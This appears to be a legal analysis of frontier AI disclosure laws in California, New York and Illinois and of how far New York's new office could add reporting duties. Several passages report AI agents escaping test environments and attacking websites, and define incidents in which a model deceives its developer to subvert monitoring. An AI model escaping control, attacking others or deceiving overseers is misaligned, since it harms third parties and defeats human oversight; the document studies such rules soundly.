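# Disclosure duties for frontier AI developers and regulators' powers to expand them

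## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and how a regulator can be allowed to ask for more

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government agency how they handle the dangers of those models. Three US states have such laws. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which was introduced as SB 315 and became law in July 2026, takes effect the same day. Each law lists the documents a developer must disclose and what they must cover. Whether a regulator can add to that list without a new statute depends on a few phrases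 that differ between the three laws.

Developers have most of the information relevant to safety. They test models before release and see how unreleased models behave inside the company, where outsiders don't see them. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory and standardized.

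The same findings describe the frontier of AI as "rapidly evolving", so any fixed list can fall behind in whom it covers and what it requires. All three laws identify models by the computing power used to train them, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that better algorithms can produce highly capable models below such a threshold. Models may also start doing things that no item on the list describes. California's legislators expected to deal with at least part of this by legislating again. Their findings say that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The alternative is delegated power, which is authority a legislature gives an agency to make binding requirements within a statute's purposes.

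### The duties the three states share

The three laws are very similar, even in their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a large frontier developer is one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

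Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois ("the Agency" below). In New York, they report to a new unit of the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The Paypers identifies this unit as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT ("the office" below).

| Document | Who owes it | To whom | By when |
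|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and 1 January 2028 in Illinois |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: the office. Illinois: the Agency and the Attorney General | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
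| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | The same agencies (in Illinois, the Agency) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, in New York and Illinois only | The office; the Agency | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |

The most important disclosure is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), and the use of outside evaluators. None of the laws prescribes what those thresholds or safeguards should be, but a large developer must follow the framework it has written. In California, a breach can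 bring a penalty of up to $1 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. A developer can therefore expand or reduce its own binding duties by changing its framework, without anyone's consent. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The transparency report requires less detail. Most developers must provide information such as release dates, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The duty to report begins when a developer deploys a model, which the statutes define as making it available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company for six months requires no report during that time.

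Under a separate duty, developers must send a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The statutes word this duty loosely and leave the method of assessment and the measurements to the developer. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to the change.

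Suppose a regulator wanted each large frontier developer to file a quarterly report on how much of its AI research its own models carry out. This hypothetical duty, the example filing, is a useful test because it is close to the existing duties, but none of the three statutes lists it. A developer might well include the figure in its quarterly summary if it thought the figure relevant to catastrophic risk, but it could also leave it out and still comply.

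### Publishing and filing in confidence

The framework and the transparency report are public, but a developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go only to the regulator. In California, they arrive through a portal on the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center and are exempt from the state's public-records law. New York and Illinois have equivalent exemptions. The public gets only an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

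State offices may share confidential disclosures with other parts of government. California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. New York's office may also forward the internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies, a power SB 53 does not explicitly give California's offices.

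A regulator can ask for franker material in a confidential filing than in a published one, because the developer's rivals will not see it, so the example filing would probably have to be confidential. The exemptions from public-records law apply to named kinds of report, so a new kind of filing would not automatically be exempt. A regulator that created one would need to fit it into a protected category or rely on whatever general protection state law gives to trade secrets.

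### Statute, regulation, guidance and form

A requirement can come from four kinds of document, some more binding than others. A legislature passes a statute, which can authorize an agency to issue regulations that are also binding. The agency usually does this through rulemaking, a process of public notice and comment. A regulation can fill in or clarify a statute but generally cannot override it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can update its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law, and often knows the subject better, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and withstands legal challenges that could overturn a regulation.

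Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or what it recommends. It is not binding by itself, but a statute can make it enforceable. Under SB 53, for example, California may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute for its own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the document then violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards.

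When the law makes a form compulsory, the agency's power to impose duties through it depends on what the law lets the agency put on it. The Office of Emergency Services already uses a compulsory form outside AI. California's *Health and Safety Code section 25510.1* requires a business that owes a follow-up notice after a chemical emergency to submit it on a form the office has approved, and the office may adopt guidelines for using the form. The duty to give notice comes from federal law. If a statute instead requires a form to contain whatever the agency demands, the agency can use the form to add new duties.

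### Four kinds of clause

How much an agency may add, by any of these routes, depends on how the legislature ended its list. Four kinds of clause recur in disclosure law:

- A closed list names everything the developer must supply. Example: a transparency report in California must give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and four other particulars.
- A catch-all clause ends or supplements a list by letting the regulator ask for other information. Example: a disclosure statement in Illinois must contain "all the information required by the Agency".
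- A completeness clause requires whatever further information is needed to keep the required statements from misleading. Example: a developer that had to report a passed safety test would also have to report that the model had recognized it as a test.
- A power to change thresholds or definitions lets the regulator redraw a term on which the duties depend. Example: a California agency could have reset the computing threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

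A catch-all lets the regulator decide what else to ask for, whereas a completeness clause leaves that judgment to the filer, at the risk that a regulator or court later disagrees. A completeness clause also applies only to statements the filer already has to make, so it could not create a duty to make the example filing where none existed. The three state laws have a weaker provision, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer can comply with that ban on many subjects by saying nothing about them.

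Powers over definitions usually change who must report, but redefining a term like "critical safety incident" can also change what goes into a report. Some of these powers are much broader than others. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to define, and keep updating, all the technical conditions that would trigger its reporting requirements. SB 1047 would have let the agency set only the computing power threshold. A second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, was written into the bill itself, so only the legislature could have changed it.

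New York's RAISE Act has two catch-all clauses, one on the contents of the disclosure statement and one on additional reporting and publication, while California has none.

### California's mostly closed list

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services one express power to make regulations, which provides another way to comply rather than adding duties. The office may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, so that a developer can meet the federal standard instead. If the federal standard later falls below California's, the office must revoke the designation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, New York's regulator has broad rulemaking authority and California's does not.

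The office has a little room to ask for more. It must set up a reporting mechanism that "includes" four items: the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. "Includes" does not mean "is limited to", so the office could presumably add a fifth field to its portal, but nothing in the statute would require a developer to fill it in. Another provision also suggests that extra disclosure is voluntary, since developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

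Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it cannot change them itself. It must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and practical matters such as whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The three definitions determine who must report, and the department's advisory role does not extend to the definition of "critical safety incident" or to what reports must contain. New York's office and the Illinois Agency may use their yearly reports to recommend changes to any part of their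 statutes.

This restraint looks deliberate. SB 1047 would have let an agency set the computing threshold by regulation. SB 53, from the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, a year later, provides only for a recommendation on the comparable task. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

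The law's first year has yielded little public data. The first official summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the tracker entry for the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the state has not yet published any count of the reports it received. In late summer 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' websites (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to report such events only in some cases. Loss of control over a model and unauthorized access to model weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized,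 which must be on a very large scale. The only category that requires no harm applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that leaves its test environment and hacks a website, without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, can therefore fall outside every category.

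Governor Newsom responded on 18 September by telling the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes in state law by 16 November. His requests included wider incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", independent verification of the frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The agencies could draft proposals, but SB 53's list of critical safety incidents is closed, and the law gave neither agency authority to change it, even to close an obvious gap. A clause like New York's would at least have given them some basis for claiming that authority.

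California did legislate on a related subject that same month, adopting two statutes that establish a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A legislature that meets every year and cares about the subject can therefore update a closed list fairly quickly, but each addition needs its own bill, which has to survive lobbying and a possible veto.

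### What Illinois adds

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. California's and New York's laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, and its pay cannot depend on the result. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General.

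California and New York both considered requiring third-party audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces how an audit requirement was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before final passage, and how New York dropped a similar provision after fierce opposition. If a regulator later used delegated power to require audits, a developer could object that the legislature had already considered and rejected the idea.

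It is less clear in Illinois than in California whether the Agency may add duties of its own. The Act has no general rulemaking section, and for incident reporting the Agency designates even federal substitutes by posting a notice on its website. But the section on disclosure statements repeats New York's words almost exactly. The statement must follow the form and manner that the Agency prescribes on its website and contain "all the information required by the Agency". Read literally, that lets the Agency add questions by changing a web form. The Act leaves unclear whether the Agency would first have to go through rulemaking, and the details it lists for the statement are corporate, such as names, addresses, owners and contacts.

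The example filing would fit poorly in a disclosure statement in any case. A developer renews its Illinois statement once a year, when ownership of the model is transferred, or when the information in it materially changes, so the Agency could obtain a yearly figure with occasional updates but has no evident power to demand a quarterly one. The Act's list of records exempt from freedom-of-information requests also doesn't include disclosure statements, so a figure for how much of a developer's research its models perform would lack the specific protection it would have in an internal-use summary.

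## New York's RAISE Act: the two clauses that let an office add to the list

The wording that Illinois repeats comes from section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act, the section on the disclosure statement. Illinois left out a second New York clause, in section 1429 ("Rulemaking authority"), which mentions "additional reporting or publication requirements" without tying them to any particular document. The office could try to require the example filing under either clause, but a developer could plausibly argue that neither is enough.

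### How the clauses entered the law

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that the legislature pass a set of agreed changes. These came in a follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, numbered S. 8828 in the State Senate. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the second chamber passed the bill on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill repealed the first version before that version took effect and replaced it with an entirely new article. It also moved the starting date from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

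The office was part of the agreed changes, so both clauses date from the second version. That version also dropped some of the first version's duties, several of which are listed in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an alert published between the two signings. Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures in detail, word their safety protocols precisely enough for others to check compliance, and transmit copies of the protocols as well as publish them. The final text keeps the last duty only as something the office may "consider" under section 1429.

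Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that most of the new text follows California's, down to identical frameworks and transparency reports. But California's SB 53 has nothing like section 1428 or 1429. New York's legislators added these two sections, which suggests that they wanted the office to have some power that California's agencies lack, although it doesn't settle how much. A developer could make the weaker argument that legislators who rewrote their law to match California's were unlikely to let an agency undo the match by regulation.

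### "All the information required by the office"

Under section 1428(2), a developer must file its disclosure statement in the form and manner that the office prescribes, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The next subdivision lists what the statement "shall identify":

- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York;
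- its owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a private company now or in the past five years, or 50% or more of a public one;
- three contacts who can answer questions from the office and other agencies.

Nothing on this list concerns safety. Whether the office can go beyond it depends on how the two subdivisions fit together.

The office's lawyers would probably argue first that the words about information must add something, because "form" and "manner" already cover the statement's layout and how to submit it. If the drafters had meant only the four listed items, they could have written "required by this section", a phrase they use later in section 1428. The section also lists what a statement must identify but does not limit the statement to those items.

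Other parts of section 1428 don't work unless the office can ask for at least a little more than the list requires. A developer must renew its statement when ownership of "the frontier model" changes hands, yet the list doesn't require it to name its models. The department must also divide the cost of administering the Act among large developers in pro rata shares, but nothing on the list would help the department calculate those shares.

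A developer would reply that the four items show what kind of document this is. Courts often read general words in light of the specific ones around them. But courts usually apply that rule to general words at the end of a list, and here the general words come first, in a separate subdivision.

The developer has a stronger argument from section 1429. The office can add reporting requirements under that section only if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's purpose. Section 1428(2) has no such condition. If the office could put any question it liked on the disclosure form, it would rarely need section 1429, and the condition in that section would give developers little protection.

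The renewal schedule also suits a register of companies better than a system for monitoring risk, since a statement can remain in effect for two years if nothing material changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the statement as a list of identity, contact and ownership details. This fits the narrow reading, but the paper is a compliance summary that doesn't analyze the general words.

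A sensible middle position would let the office ask for whatever it needs to identify and supervise the filer. That could include the names of the developer's frontier models, the computing power used to train them and the revenue that makes the developer "large". The share of AI research that the models perform is much harder to include, because it describes the company's internal activity rather than its identity.

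If the office did add that figure to the form, it might receive updates more often than every two years. A material change to anything in the statement triggers a renewal, so a developer whose research share rose from 30% to 60% in six months would probably have to file again. As in Illinois, though, the developer would not have to report quarterly, and it could dispute whether each change was material. Federal foreign-agent law has a comparable clause alongside a much longer list.

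### What "consider" authorizes

The first of Section 1429's two sentences authorizes the office to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The second contains the condition about safety and transparency and provides that the office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements.

Read narrowly, "consider" means that the office may study new requirements but not impose them. The drafters evidently knew how to grant a power to make rules, since they wrote "adopt" in the sentence just before and again in section 1422(8), which lets the office adopt regulations designating federal substitutes for New York's incident-reporting rules. On this reading, the office would put its conclusions in the recommendations in its annual report, and the legislature would then decide, much as in California.

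The narrow reading gives the office permission it doesn't need, since an agency can think about a reporting requirement without a statute's approval. It also makes the condition rather odd. Thinking about a requirement does nothing for safety or transparency, while imposing one might, so a determination that "doing so" will help makes sense only if the office can impose the requirement. The section's heading also supports the broader reading.

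The second sentence is itself one of "the provisions of this article", so a rule that imposed an additional reporting requirement could count as implementing it and so fall under the first sentence. That reading would support Davis Wright Tremaine's broad view of the office's authority.

The word "consider" also appears in section 1422(5), which both sides could cite. One sentence there provides that the office "may transmit" incident reports to other governmental bodies, and another that it "shall consider transmitting" them to the Attorney General. The drafters granted the power separately from the duty to consider using it. A developer would say that section 1429 contains no separate grant of power. The office would say that its general power to adopt rules is that grant.

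On balance, the reading that allows adoption is more convincing, because the alternative leaves the sentence with almost no effect. It is still uncertain, because the legislature could have written "may require" if it wanted to delegate the power to create new duties, and New York's courts have their own tests for how far an agency can go under general language.

### The examples in section 1429

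The examples at the end of the second sentence would matter a good deal in court. The first part reads "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", and the comma may be a mistake. As written, the phrase gives two examples, information about what happened after an incident and the sharing of plans and protocols. Without the comma, it would describe plans for sharing information after an incident. The last example, "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", is clearer.

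The examples are modest additions, however one punctuates them. Each concerns an incident that the Act already covers or a safety document that the developer already has. A court that interpreted the clause in light of these examples might let the office ask for follow-up reports and supporting documents, but not for a measurement that no developer had to make before. The words "including but not limited to" before the examples weaken this argument but do not defeat it.

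The example filing falls somewhere in between. It would require a new figure, and possibly a new method for producing it, since companies may disagree about what counts as a model carrying out research. Its subject is less novel, because the Act already requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In its findings, the legislature also said it wanted more public information about frontier AI capabilities, and monitoring in case dangerous ones emerge. The office could therefore connect the figure to the Act's purpose fairly easily. The weak point in its case would be that companies would have to create new information rather than send in what they already have.

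The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 are an easier case. New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so such an escape can go unreported there too. The office cannot rewrite the definition, but under the broader reading of section 1429 it could require a separate report for near misses. Developers would presumably have already recorded these events, and the link to incident reporting is obvious.

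Even on the broadest reading, section 1429 covers only "reporting or publication requirements for information", so it would not support a duty to run a particular test or stay below a fixed level of risk. In September 2026, Hochul suggested that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office might require developers to report whether they have a kill switch and how often they test it, but requiring them to build one would almost certainly take another statute.

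### A quieter route through the quarterly summary

The office could also try to get much of what it wanted without relying on the word "consider". Under section 1422(2), large developers must already give the office a quarterly summary of their internal-use risk assessments, and the first sentence of section 1429 lets the office make rules to implement existing provisions. A rule could specify that an adequate summary must describe the evidence behind the assessment, including any figures on how much research the models did.

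This route has a firmer legal basis because the duty to report already exists, and the schedule is quarterly from the start. But the duty is limited to a "summary", and a developer can summarize only an assessment it has made, so a developer that never measured the research share could truthfully leave it out. The office could try to close this gap by defining what counts as an assessment, but it would then be telling developers how to evaluate their own risk, which the Act leaves to them. Such a rule would look more like a new duty than implementation, and the office would again have to rely on the second sentence.

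### Which penalties would apply

The Act has two sets of penalties, and the route the office chose would affect which one a developer faced.

| | Section 1428(5) | Section 1427 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The office, after notice and a hearing | The Attorney General, in a civil action |
| Amount | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
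| Main grounds | A missing disclosure statement, false information in it, or an unpaid share of the office's costs | A missing or non-compliant document, an unreported incident, a prohibited false statement, or a breach of the developer's own framework |

If the office adopted the example filing by rule under section 1429 and a developer refused to comply, the Attorney General could arguably sue. The Attorney General can sue over a document that a large developer had to publish or transmit "under this article", and a report required by a valid rule arguably qualifies because the rule would take its force from the article. Section 1424 refers to duties imposed "by this article", which is narrower, so the drafters may have chosen "under" deliberately. That word alone is weak support for a $3 million claim, but the more natural reading favors the Attorney General. If each missed quarter counted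 as a separate violation, penalties for a year of refusal could reach $10 million.

If the office had instead put the question on the disclosure form, a developer that left it blank might face only the daily penalty of $1,000. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The penalty would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million maximum that the Attorney General can seek for a first violation.

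The Attorney General might also be able to sue, because the daily penalty is "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act and a disclosure statement is a document the developer sends to the state. The developer would answer that the drafters used "filed" for the statement and "transmit" for other reports, and deliberately gave the statement its own penalties.

Section 1428(1) may matter more than the fines. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. If the office can decide what a statement must contain, it might treat a statement with one unanswered question as invalid, and the developer would then be operating unlawfully in New York.

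In practice, the office has less power over such a developer than this suggests. The Act does not expressly allow the office to reject a statement or order a developer to stop. Section 1424 preserves remedies under other laws, and the Attorney General might seek an injunction under one of them. A judge who saw that much at stake would also have more reason to read "all the information required by the office" narrowly.

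Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the Attorney General's penalties and Section 1428 apply only to large developers. The office could perhaps require every frontier developer to report near misses, but the Act has no penalty for a smaller developer that ignored the requirement.

### Whether new information would stay confidential

Section 1422(6) exempts two kinds of report from New York's Freedom of Information Law: critical safety incident reports and reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". The reference to section 1421 seems to be a drafting mistake. That section requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess internal-use risk, but it doesn't require them to send the office any assessments. That duty is in section 1422. Taken literally, the exemption doesn't cover the quarterly summaries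 it was presumably meant to protect. A court would have good reason to correct the error, since section 1422(2) provides for developers to submit the summaries "confidentially".

Newly required information has less protection. A near-miss report is by definition not a report of a critical safety incident, a separate report on research automation wouldn't clearly be a report of a risk assessment, and the exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. These filings would have only general protections, such as the one for trade secrets. The existing exemption would probably cover the example filing if it were part of the quarterly summary, which is another advantage of putting it there.

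Two other provisions offer partial protection. The office must limit staff access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", a phrase broad enough to include the example filing. But limiting staff access to a document doesn't exempt it from a public-records request. Section 1422(5) also exempts "any report" that the office passes to another governmental body. Read in isolation, those words would protect a new filing once the office forwarded it, but not before. But the rest of the subdivision concerns only incident reports and internal-use summaries, so "any report" probably means one of those.

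The governmental bodies that receive these documents could include regulators in California or Illinois. New York's exemption wouldn't control what another state's public-records law required once that state had the documents.

The redaction right in section 1421(5) raises a similar problem because it applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". If the office required a new item in the transparency report, a developer could argue that the right applied. That argument would be harder to make for a separate publication required under section 1429, and a confidential filing isn't a publication.

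The last example in section 1429 involves large developers sending the office a copy of their frameworks. They already publish these, so sending the public version would accomplish very little. The example makes more sense if the office could ask for the unredacted text. Neither the redaction right nor the public-records exemption would clearly apply to that copy, so developers would have good reason to resist sending it. The office could write a redaction right into its own rule, but it might not be able to create a new exemption from the public-records law that way.

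### The office before the law takes effect

Hochul announced the office, DIGIT, early in 2026. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes plans for it to oversee the state's laws on AI and digital technology generally, not just the RAISE Act. DIGIT didn't hire its first full-time employee, Deputy Director Marc Gilman, until September. Spangler reports that Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff from elsewhere in DFS were already working on the law and that the state expected to make more full-time hires in the following weeks and months.

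The office will also have help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in backing from donations and capital. Its reviewers would presumably learn more from unredacted frameworks, so the office may have a practical reason to use that part of section 1429 early.

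DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and told large developers to register by 1 January. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login and that the state's announcement named no registered companies. Outsiders therefore can't readily check whether the form is limited to the four statutory items. The form would be the first sign of how the office reads section 1428(2). The state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how.

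DFS has already settled some details through guidance. For example, the Act sets no due date for the quarterly internal-use summaries, but DFS wants each one within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

In other guidance, DFS takes the position that developers must provide both an urgent warning and a 72-hour report when an incident calls for the warning, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Act makes the 72-hour report "subject to" a separate duty to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which could be read to mean that the warning replaces the report. These interpretations stay close to the text, and neither requires a new kind of information.

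The office couldn't yet have used section 1429 to do much more, because that section doesn't take effect until January either. The state is also still setting up enforcement. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and develop policy proposals. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way. If the office creates a duty by rule, the unit's lawyers will have to decide whether the duty's legal basis is strong enough to sue for the larger penalties.

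## How far New York courts would let the office go

If the office created a new filing duty, a developer might well ask a court to annul it before the Attorney General's unit tried to collect a penalty. The court would consider whether the legislature had given the office the power to create the duty and whether the office had followed the right procedure. The question of power is harder, because New York's constitution reserves lawmaking to the legislature, and courts have annulled rules even when they seemed to fit the wording of an agency's statute.

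### The smoking case and its four considerations

The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), from the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A statute let the Public Health Council deal with "any matters affecting" public health. In February 1987 the council used that power to restrict smoking in schools, hospitals, stores, banks, taxis and many other indoor places. The legislature had passed a much narrower law in 1975, covering places like libraries and theaters, and about 40 later bills on the subject had failed.

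Judge Titone, who wrote the court's opinion, accepted that the legislature could validly grant such a broad power. But the council had used it to settle a dispute among smokers, nonsmokers and businesses without any guidance from the legislature. Four circumstances persuaded the court that the council had crossed from rulemaking into legislating, though none would have been enough alone:

- The council made value judgments. It exempted bars, conventions and small restaurants and offered waivers for financial hardship, and none of these exceptions had anything to do with health.
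- It wrote on a clean slate, creating a whole code instead of filling in the details of a policy that the legislature had chosen.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue, amid public debate and heavy lobbying.
- Writing the code took no special expertise in health.

The court annulled the entire code because the bans and exemptions formed a single compromise that judges couldn't sensibly separate. But Titone rejected the challengers' claim that the 1975 law, by listing a few places, ruled out restrictions anywhere else, since the law and the code had the same aim. By the same logic, the RAISE Act's list of reports doesn't by itself stop the office from adding another.

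### Sodas, taxis and executive pay

In 2014 the Court of Appeals struck down the New York City health board's ban on selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces. A year later it let the city's taxi commission require a particular model of vehicle, although no law mentioned choosing one manufacturer. Both agencies had broad powers. The taxi commission had stayed within its authority over the taxi industry, but the health board had gone well beyond its mandate by weighing health against business profits, taxes and personal autonomy.

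*LeadingAge v. Shah* (2018) is more useful, because the court upheld one limit and struck down another in the same set of rules. The state's Department of Health had adopted the rules after press reports of very high executive pay at nonprofit health providers that received Medicaid money. The "hard cap" barred providers from putting more than $199,000 of state money toward an executive's pay, and a related limit kept administration to 15% of the state money they spent. The "soft cap" penalized providers for paying an executive more than $199,000 from any source, unless the salary was in line with pay at comparable employers and a sufficiently independent board had approved it.

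Chief Judge DiFiore (2018), in *Matter of LeadingAge N.Y., Inc. v Shah*, upheld the hard cap. No statute mentioned executive pay, but the legislature had told the department to spend state health money efficiently, and the cap served that goal. So did the exceptions, since providers could get a waiver by showing that the limit would harm the quality or availability of care. The soft cap failed because it applied to private money. DiFiore accepted that an overpaid executive might leave less money for good doctors, but found the connection "too attenuated". The department had in effect added its own goal of holding down executive pay.

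The opinion also gave failed bills less weight. DiFiore wrote that a single unsuccessful proposal is not comparable to the repeated failures that had counted against the Public Health Council.

### DFS wins, and the court narrows *Boreali*

The Court of Appeals applied the four considerations to DFS itself in reviewing a rule that requires insurance agents and brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they recommend life insurance or an annuity. Judge Singas (2022), writing for a unanimous court in *Matter of Independent Ins. Agents & Brokers of N.Y., Inc.*, upheld the rule. The legislature had authorized DFS to set professional standards for people who sell insurance, no bill on the subject had failed, and DFS had more than a decade of experience with an earlier version of the rule.

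This precedent is of limited help to the office. DFS's powers over insurers come from statutes other than the RAISE Act, which is part of the General Business Law, and AI developers aren't financial firms. The office would have to rely on the Act alone, and has no earlier AI rule to build on.

*In the Matter of Terrence Stevens* (2023) may help the office more. New York's Commission on Forensic Science had let police search the state's DNA databank for likely relatives of an unknown suspect. The statute didn't mention such searches, but it directed the commission to define a "match" and to make rules for using the data. Chief Judge Wilson held that *Boreali* didn't apply at all, because that case concerned an exceedingly broad grant of power. Where the grant is specific, the court only has to interpret the statute. Wilson was also very reluctant to infer anything from later bills that had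 failed.

New York Focus' *New York's Top Court Just Narrowed the Case That Spelled Doom* (2023) presented the ruling as part of a shift toward letting agencies regulate more. But the decision was close, and Freeman (2023), who summarizes New York appeals, noted a long dissent by three judges who thought the choice involved too much policy for the commission to make. Wilson had taken a generous view of agency power before, objecting to how the *LeadingAge* majority applied *Boreali* and saying he would have upheld the soft cap too, according to the law firm Garfunkel Wild's *court of appeals affirms lower courts decision striking down soft cap*.

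On 21 May 2026 the same court ruled unanimously against the Office of Children and Family Services, which had created a "Host Family Home" program as an alternative to the state's voluntary foster care system. The New York State Bar Association (2026) said the program removed courts, lawyers and government-paid preventive services from the process. The judges annulled the program because it undermined a carefully designed system and contravened protections the legislature had built into it, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Host Family Foster Program Must Be Abolished, Judges Say* (2026).

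An extra report wouldn't normally remove anyone's protections, so the foster care ruling poses little threat to section 1429. The ruling would matter more if the office replaced a confidential filing with one that the public-records exemption didn't cover.

### Adopting a rule properly

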